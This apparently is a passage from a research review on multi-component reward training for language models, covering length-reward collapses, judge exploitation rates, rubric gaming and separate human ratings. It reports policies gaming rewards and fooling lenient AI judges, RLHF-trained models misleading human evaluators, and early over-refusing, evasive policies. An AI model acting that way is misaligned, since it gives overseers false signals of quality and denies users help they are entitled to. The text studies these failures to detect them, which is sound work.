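Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a case in *ORPG* where the verdict does change. They used GRPO to train the same 4B model on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens. They then scored it on five math benchmarks, generating responses of up to 8,192 tokens and scoring shortened copies of these to simulate lower limits.

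| Response limit | Untrained model | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 4,096 tokens | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| 8,192 tokens | 65.5% | 60.7% |

The trained model is about seven points better at the two lower limits and five points worse at the highest. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens hardly helped it, whereas the untrained model gained almost 12 points. Without a primary-only run, we can't tell from these numbers how much of the loss came from the length reward. They are still a strong reason to evaluate with a limit that few of the untrained model's responses reach, and to report how many do.

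Comparing against a primary-only run can also mislead if the test problems are too hard. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family, on the same hard math problems. The primary-only run got 20.1% of its attempts right. The run with the summed reward collapsed to answers of about eight tokens but still got 17.2% right, because bare guesses are sometimes correct. The 2.9-point gap is barely larger than the noise of about two points that the paper reports for its held-out scores. The model had stopped working through the problems, but its correctness fell only slightly because even the primary-only run rarely solved them. The collapse would have been much more visible on test problems that the primary-only run usually solves.

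Comparing pass@4 with single-attempt accuracy can help spot a model that has fallen back on guessing. For the 4B model trained on the summed brevity reward, allowing four attempts instead of one raised accuracy only from 0.207 to 0.220, presumably because the model kept repeating the same guess. In the primary-only run, the same change raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.634.

Separate averages don't show how often a single response earns both rewards, so it helps to count that too. With the 4B model, 11.8% of the primary-only run's answers were both correct and under 200 tokens, compared with 20.7% for the summed reward and 33.2% when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward. A company that had no use for longer answers could argue that the collapsed model was better than the primary-only one, but even that company could get short answers without the collapse.

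### Late collapses and the weight sweep

Developers often test reward weights in a short run or on a small model, but several of these experiments suggest that this is risky.

Li and colleagues varied the weight on the negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5 while training the 1.7B model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but by the end nearly all answers were negative at every weight. Only 2–3% of attempts were correct, compared with 31% in the primary-only run. With the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 was low enough to prevent the collapse, and pass@4 reached 0.616. The same weight on the brevity reward did not prevent a collapse in the 4B model, which ended at 0.213. A weight that prevents collapse with one model and one auxiliary reward may therefore fail if either changes.

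There was even less warning with the 30B model. With the negative-answer reward, its correctness stayed within about 2% of the primary-only run for most of training, then fell to 0.044. With a brevity reward for answers under 512 tokens, the median answer length fell from 586 tokens to nine early in training, then recovered and kept swinging. The last checkpoint got 57.9% of attempts right, compared with 70.8% for the primary-only run. Comparing only these final scores would suggest a moderate loss, but the full curve shows that the model had repeatedly moved towards bare guesses and back.

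A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the theory left out, did not solve the problem either. In the math runs with the 1.7B and 4B models, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 was too weak to prevent the collapse. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the models' correctness stayed close to the untrained level. Li and colleagues tested only these two values, so a coefficient between them might work better.

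### When a component stops tracking quality

The correctness reward in these experiments comes from an answer key or a set of tests, so a higher score nearly always means more correct answers. Learned and automatic scores are less reliable and can keep rising while the responses get worse.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The other, an intent score, checks whether the model's line serves the same purpose as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information.

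The first training runs each used a single reward component, and a separate evaluation score was plotted against that component. For both components, the evaluation score rose at first and later fell. The turning point is called the proxy point, because beyond it the component is no longer a good proxy for quality.

To find the best combination of the two scores, they pooled the measurements from both sets of runs, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together, and took its highest point. This joint point differed from the pair of single proxy points, probably because the two components are correlated. Training on intent alone also changes METEOR, so the turning point in that run was measured at one particular METEOR score. At a different METEOR score, intent might stop being useful earlier or later.

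In a further experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained models to reach chosen target values for both components and stay there. Targets at the joint point gave better evaluation scores than targets at the two single points. Raising or lowering the joint targets by 10% made the results worse.

The evaluation score averaged three measures of word overlap with the human reply and three measures of variety and length, and did not include human judgments. Moskovitz and colleagues looked for an evaluation score that would fall when training pushed the components too far, so their experiment can illustrate how two turning points interact but is not evidence of how often such turning points occur. The joint point is also the peak of a fitted surface, and none of the original runs reached it.

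Developers should plot each reward component against at least one held-out measure. A safe maximum found for one component alone may be wrong once training includes the others.

### Advantages, gradients and single-component runs

Component scores show a decline only after it has happened. Some researchers also measure how each component influences the model during training, which might give earlier warning.

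Fang and colleagues record two such quantities. The first is the typical size of each component's advantage. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, this is roughly the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total, the ratio that measured a component's influence in the theory. The second is the angle between the components' gradients. A component's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that component fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict, meaning that a small step along one gradient would lower the other component.

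The paper compares two ways of combining the gradients in 100-step runs with Qwen3-4B. One adds them. The other, the paper's own method ORPG, partly evens out the gradients' sizes when they agree and removes the opposing parts when they conflict.

| | Steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, simple addition | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Cosine, ORPG | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Updates in conflict, simple addition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
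| Updates in conflict, ORPG | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Size of helpfulness advantage, simple addition | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Size of helpfulness advantage, ORPG | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The ORPG run did better on both components despite the conflicts between its gradients. Over the last 20 steps, its helpfulness reward averaged 1.52, compared with 1.15 for simple addition, and its harmlessness reward averaged 2.01, compared with 1.74. Perhaps the model had already made the improvements that served both goals, and those that remained required trade-offs. Whatever the cause, conflict between gradients is not by itself evidence that either component got worse. Because neither method traded one component for the other, the experiment can't establish whether gradients would give early warning of compensatory gaming.

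Recording the size of the advantages takes almost no extra compute because they are already available during training. Comparing gradients requires computing and storing a full gradient for each component, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model.

Li and colleagues use a different test before the main run. They train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has drifted from the original. They have each copy generate text and compare the probabilities that the copy and the original model assign to each token. The reasoning is that the original model very rarely produces a shortcut such as a bare nine-token answer, so a copy that has adopted the shortcut generates text with very low probability under the original model, and its drift is large.

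In all eight comparisons, the copy trained on the auxiliary reward drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. The measurement has to use text from the trained copy. When Li and colleagues used text from the original model instead, the result reversed for the 4B model with the brevity reward, where drift was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. The original model almost never writes bare answers, so its text barely shows the new habit.

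This test requires one short run per component and could flag an exploitable reward before the main run starts. But all four auxiliary rewards had easy shortcuts that were rare in the original model. If a shortcut is already common there, a copy can adopt it without drifting far, and the test could wrongly identify that component as the most trustworthy.

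## Human ratings on separate axes

Learned scores can stop tracking quality, but developers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward rises, as Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out in *The Alignment Ceiling*. The most direct check is to show people responses from two checkpoints and ask them to judge one quality at a time.

Asking raters only which response is better overall can hide a trade between qualities. Suppose raters compare two checkpoints on 1,000 prompts and each checkpoint wins half the time. Nothing may have changed, or the later checkpoint may have become much safer and much less helpful, with the two changes cancelling out. Raters have to combine the qualities in their heads to choose a winner, so their overall preference is another composite with unrecorded weights.

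*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different errors lower a response's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers (people paid per task online) scored 900 texts, mostly model responses, from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. A model that learned to refuse less but make more factual errors could therefore be preferred overall.

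### Separate tasks and Elo scores

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers rate helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round of data had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. The instructions were short, and the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

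To compare many models, they turned the win rates into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If model A's score is D points above model B's, then

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 35 points means a 55% win rate, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. As with reward-model scores, only differences on the same axis are meaningful. Each axis needs its own set of comparisons.

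The Elo formula has the same form as the one that links reward-model scores to preferences, so one point of learned reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. Human ratings can therefore be used to check a learned component reward. For example, if the helpfulness score rises by one point between two checkpoints, raters should prefer the later one for helpfulness about 73% of the time. A much lower win rate suggests that the score no longer tracks helpfulness. When Bai, Jones and colleagues compared successive checkpoints this way, the Elo scores from crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions.

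They also found that many policies from an earlier stage of the project were evasive, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Splitting the learned score by type of prompt helped explain this. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored near the top of the range in the human comparison data, but on helpfulness prompts it scored well inside the range. The researchers concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, probably because refusing is easier to learn than helping.

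The rating task was one cause of the problem. Red-teamers always picked the worse response, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like.

### Plotting two axes, and what raters are told

With two Elo scores per checkpoint, developers can plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, then join the checkpoints in order. The path rises to the right when both qualities improve and falls to the right when the model gains helpfulness but loses harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) plots several training runs this way, using 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 checkpoints. The models trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between the two qualities. Models whose harmlessness feedback came from an AI were less harmful at the same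 level of helpfulness.

The plot also depends on how the researchers word the questions. In the earlier project, raters chose the more harmful or more harmless response. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told raters to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. The second model's harmlessness Elo even fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive. They had also switched crowdworker suppliers, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

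*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tells raters to give a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. This may be a sensible way to collect training data, but it makes a trade harder to spot. If raters judge only the risk of harm, a model that starts refusing more will score higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness, the pattern that indicates a trade. Both scores may fall if the harmlessness question also penalises refusals, so the model seems to be getting worse overall. For diagnosis, a narrow question such as "which response is less likely to cause harm?" is better, and developers should keep the wording fixed for the whole run.

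### Separate annotation in Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank the same pair of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. Before ranking, a worker checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", for example, the response that complied was more helpful, and the one that refused and explained the legal risks was more harmless.

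The researchers trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, over three rounds, collecting new annotations in each. This table compares the final model with the original.

| | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in helpfulness Elo | +364 | +245 |
| Gain in harmlessness Elo | +238 | +268 |

The human figures correspond to win rates of about 89% for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Crowdworkers also labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People and GPT-4 both scored the final model higher on helpfulness and harmlessness, so there is no sign that the model traded one for the other. They disagreed about which had improved more.

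Their method adjusts the weight on harmlessness during training. They also tried seven fixed weights, with GPT-4 judging each quality separately. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether separate questions give more consistent answers. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. These differences are fairly large, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree about half the time. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and less than 80% of the combined ones. The later *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) includes both separate and single preferences for the same question-answer pairs, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

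### Recent practice

OpenAI used separate human ratings to evaluate the safety training behind GPT-5. It had trained its earlier model o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to give as much help as the safety policy allows. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training.

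They drew 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT use. Three to five reviewers looked at each pair of responses, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They rated each response's safety from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful response and the one that balanced the two better. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy.

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
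|---|---|---|
| Smaller models: share of ratings that were safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Smaller models: helpfulness win rate | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of ratings that were safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: helpfulness win rate | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The win rates don't add up to 1 because of ties. Safety and helpfulness both improved in each comparison. Reviewers also preferred the new models overall, but that preference alone couldn't have ruled out the possibility that safety had fallen and a large gain in helpfulness had outweighed the loss.

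The uncertainty is probably larger than reported. The average safety scores of the smaller models have standard errors of about 0.009, which would require over 6,000 independent ratings. There were only 2,000 prompts, so the calculation apparently counted every reviewer's rating separately, even though reviewers of the same response tend to agree. Even if the standard errors were doubled, the gain of 0.06 in the average safety score would be about 2.5 standard errors above zero.

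Other recent studies are much smaller. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four people with two to three years' experience of safety evaluation rated safety and helpfulness separately, on 30 prompts per model. *SEDATE* (2026), which tests a safety method in seven languages, used 70 pairs of responses. Its raters saw the responses in random order without method labels, and judged which was safer and which was more coherent. The method won or tied on safety for 76% of prompts and on coherence for 66%, and the paper concludes that the safety gain did not reduce coherence. The 66% figure doesn't establish this, because it combines wins and ties. The method lost on the other 34%, so if 40% of the pairs were ties, it would have won only 26%, fewer than it lost. Developers looking for a trade should compare wins with losses and report ties separately.

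### When confident wording hides errors

Raters can answer a narrow question consistently and still get it wrong. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding hidden instructions to prompts that told models to respond cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then marked the responses for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

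| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the accuracy of the three kinds of response in opposite orders. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have judged the assertive responses the most accurate, even though the researchers found the most errors in them. So if training makes a model more assertive, its human factuality ratings could improve while its accuracy gets worse.

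The researchers' figures are less certain than they look. They checked about 300 responses across five kinds of instruction, so 24.6% and 12.5% probably mean that only about 14 and 6 responses had errors. They also acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The evidence that assertive responses contain more errors is therefore weak, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

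A second test in the same paper found a halo effect, in which a general impression affects ratings of specific qualities. The researchers sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Raters marked it down for factual accuracy too, although the instructions asked them to judge each kind of error separately.

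Later work suggests that training can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). The questions had known answers, so the researchers could count how often people judged a wrong answer correct. After training on human preferences, the models were no better at the tasks, but this false positive rate rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

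*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding about confident wording beyond English. Tone is also an unreliable sign of errors in recent models, since *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedging in 75.3% of wrong answers.

### Better ways to ask

Hiding the models' names prevents raters from favouring one they like, but it can't hide a confident tone. Developers can measure tone as a held-out axis, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) has a good design for this. Raters saw two texts making the same claim, in random positions, and said which sounded more confident. They first had to pass at least four of five screening questions, and the researchers excluded nine people who failed quality checks set in advance. If a later checkpoint sounds more confident and also gets better factuality ratings, developers should verify the facts before concluding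 that factuality improved.

Another option is to control the tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) swaps words such as "might" and "definitely" to produce hedged, neutral and confident versions, and assigns the tone at random, whether or not the text contains an error. Swapping words isolates tone better than asking a model to write assertively, which can also change the content. Developers could use similar edits to give both checkpoints' responses a neutral tone before rating, provided someone checks that the edits don't change the claims.

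Expert raters should catch more errors, partly because they know the subject and usually have more time. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 to inspect two responses for every type of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes per pair. Bai, Jones and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken links.

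The strongest remedy is to include questions with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did. Developers can then plot the share of answers that are correct alongside the share that raters accept as correct. If only the accepted share rises, the model is getting more persuasive without getting more accurate.

### How many comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new checkpoint has become less helpful than the old one. If nothing has changed, the new checkpoint should win 50% of comparisons. A fall to 45%, or about 35 Elo points, might be worth catching. The usual formula for the number of independent comparisons is

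n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.45. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 783 comparisons for one quality. A 90% chance of detection requires about 1,050. A fall to 40% requires only about 194, since halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number. With 70 comparisons, the number of pairs in *SEDATE*, a developer could reliably detect only a fall to about 34%.

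Ties don't show which response is better, so if 17% of pairs are ties, as in OpenAI's comparison of the smaller models, the number of pairs the developer needs rises to about 940. Comparing each checkpoint with a third model, instead of comparing the two checkpoints directly, takes about 1,565 comparisons per checkpoint, or four times as many in total as a direct comparison without ties.

Disagreement among raters matters even more. Suppose one response in every pair is more helpful and all raters are equally good at spotting it. The 69% agreement on helpfulness in Safe RLHF would then mean each rater is right about 81% of the time. A true win rate of 45% would appear as about 47%, and distinguishing it from 50% would take roughly 2,100 comparisons. Agreement on the single overall question was 61.65%, and at that level it would take about 3,400.

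Extra ratings of the same pair are a poor substitute for more prompts. At 69% agreement, collecting four ratings per pair raises the original 783 ratings to the equivalent of only about 1,700, because the four raters partly repeat each other. It is usually better to have one person rate each pair, and more than one person rate a smaller set to measure agreement.

To show that helpfulness hasn't fallen, a developer needs a confidence interval that excludes the largest acceptable loss. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a tiny study would almost always produce one. With 783 comparisons, an observed win rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out a fall to 45%.

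The cost is manageable for simple questions. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair for ratings of overall quality or style, so 783 comparisons would cost about £235 before platform fees. Comparing a final checkpoint on two qualities with both the starting model and a primary-only run would cost about £940. Comparing each of ten checkpoints from a run with the next on both qualities would cost about £4,200. Expert fact-checking of 783 pairs would cost nearly £20,000 at £50 an hour and half an hour per pair.

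It is cheaper to have an AI judge do most of the rating and have people check it. *DailySafe* (2026) has Claude Opus 5.5 judge safety and helpfulness separately, with human validation on 300 conversations. A sample of that size can measure an agreement rate of around 85% to within about four percentage points. But an average agreement rate wouldn't show whether the judge, like the crowdworkers, rates confident responses too highly. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewriting scientific papers in a more confident style raised the review scores that GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 gave them.

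## AI judges: checking a gain criterion by criterion

An AI judge can grade thousands of responses at every checkpoint, so developers can check a gain on each criterion of a rubric instead of on one or two broad qualities. If a rubric score rises but the responses haven't improved, the likely cause is either that the training judge is passing criteria the responses don't meet, or that it is applying the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out a quality that got worse.

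Developers can separate these faults with two comparisons. To check whether the policy has fooled the training judge, they have a stronger reference judge grade the same responses against the same rubric, so any difference in score comes from the judges. To find a loss that the rubric doesn't count, they keep the same judge but have it grade the responses against held-out criteria or without a rubric. If they change the judge and the criteria together, they can't tell which one caused the difference.

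### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges on the same rubrics in medicine and science. In each domain, they trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

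Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Here is a made-up example with four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, this checkpoint | Panel judges that accept it |
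|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two warning signs | 5 | Fail | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why the dose must change | 3 | Fail | Pass | 0 of 3 |
| Advises a follow-up visit | 2 | Fail | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| States the diagnosis | 4 | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects 3 of that weight, so the exploitation rate is 30%. The follow-up visit doesn't count as a wrong credit because one panel judge accepts it. The calculation excludes the diagnosis because the training judge had already passed it.

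Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 before slipping to 0.360, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close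 to that score.

However, the exploitation rate can rise even if the policy has learned no new way to exploit the judge. The policy samples its responses at random, so a criterion it meets half the time will often switch from fail to pass without any learning. Once real improvements run out, these random switches make up more of the new credit, which can raise the rate. The flat rate under the strong judge doesn't rule this out, because the policies trained with it kept improving for most of the run. It therefore helps to count the wrong credits too. The weak judge gave about seven times as many as the strong one.

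The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weighs passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong training judge is as good as the panel by this measure, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejects may have been deserved.

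An AI model described and sorted 53,447 wrong credits to show how the policy earned them. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the training judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response implied but never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These shares barely changed during training or between judges, so reading a few dozen wrong credits early on should give a developer a fair idea of later ones.

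### A check that needs no second judge

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how likely it would have been to write each response with the rubric and without it:

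gap = average of [ℓ(response, given the prompt) − ℓ(response, given the prompt and the rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the responses are more likely when the policy is given the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means that each token is typically about 82% as likely without the rubric (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). If training teaches the policy to satisfy the rubric without being given it, the gap moves towards zero.

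In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reward from the panel's verdicts, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it didn't show when to stop. But stopping at the right time gained little. Across three model sizes in medicine with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score lost 0.45% to 1.81% of panel reward, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

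The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria themselves are wrong. In both strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### What judges prefer without the rubric

Those preferences come from the reversal described earlier, in which the panel favoured the trained medical model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it. Of the qualities the panel scored from 1 to 7, only completeness improved. Relevance fell by 1.10 points and overall quality by 1.02. Conciseness fell further, factual correctness also dropped, and safety barely changed.

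Overall quality fell less with a stronger training judge. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Errors by the training judge therefore seem to explain much of the loss, and the rubric is the most likely cause of the rest.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items by what a judge has to check. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The share of safety-disclaimer items the policy satisfied rose from 26% to 60%, while the share for items that forbid something fell from 59% to 53%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In HealthBench, errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, and on its prompts overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation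 that the rubric weights shaped the policy's behavior, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

The judges that scored responses without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions defined five qualities and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate response. On the factual scale, one or two errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3, so longer responses have more chances to lose points because they make more claims. As the policy satisfied more of the items that require content, its number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). The lower factual score may therefore reflect more errors in total, without each claim being less reliable.

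### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score responses on two sets of criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on held-out criteria, written by physicians, for whether a response gets the main decision right for the user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Qwen3-4B was trained with a different AI judge, and its reward was an ordinary weighted sum of criteria.

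Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so coverage alone would have made the training look successful. The same judge scored both, so its leniency can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

When given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a long or indirect answer should not distract the user from seeking care. When the researchers repeated the training and scored intermediate checkpoints on a smaller set of prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

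The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a loss of 8 points in appropriateness instead of 28, and a gain of 18 points in coverage instead of 5.5. A judge from a third family, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores throughout but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on a balanced measure), and the gap is largest in a category called complex responses.

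The results were less consistent when the judges had no criteria. In medicine, both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in most of the pairs they decided. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weighed those qualities differently. An AI judge's overall preference, like a human's, is another composite with unrecorded weights, so specific held-out criteria are easier to interpret.

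### What the reward pays for

The paper blames the weighted sum. Under a sum, each criterion pays a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. If a policy meets criterion i with probability p_i, its expected reward is

Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i

Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight. One asks for the correct decision about emergency care, and another asks for a reminder to drink fluids. With a lot of training, the policy might raise its chance of making the right decision from 30% to 40%, which adds 0.1/30 to the reward. It can raise its chance of giving the reminder from 20% to 100% almost immediately, which adds 0.8/30. Easy components therefore have the same advantage within a single rubric as they do in the two-reward model. Two other papers share the criticism in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that additional criteria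 can offset failures on essential ones, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) warns that a flat sum ignores how criteria depend on each other.

Developers can look for this problem before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them in ways a policy might learn, and had the training judge score them again. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the right-hand column, the judge sees the same criteria in a few groups and passes a group only if every criterion in it holds.

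| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The paraphrase measures noise. It changes the reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Naming an extra item raises the reward by much more than that, and grouping the criteria removes the gain. Deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward, so a policy could drop the advice, name one extra item and gain about six points. But deletion lowers the reward just as little when the criteria are grouped, so this weakness doesn't come from the sum. Perhaps few criteria depended on the deleted sentence, or the answers had often failed those criteria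 anyway.

The test takes little compute and shows what the reward would encourage, but it doesn't reliably predict how training will change a policy. Adding correct material that nobody asked for earned 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Training then lowered the score on a separate set of general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper doesn't explain the result for writing.

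### Ruling out other causes

The researchers also retrained the medical model with one change at a time. All the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
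| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

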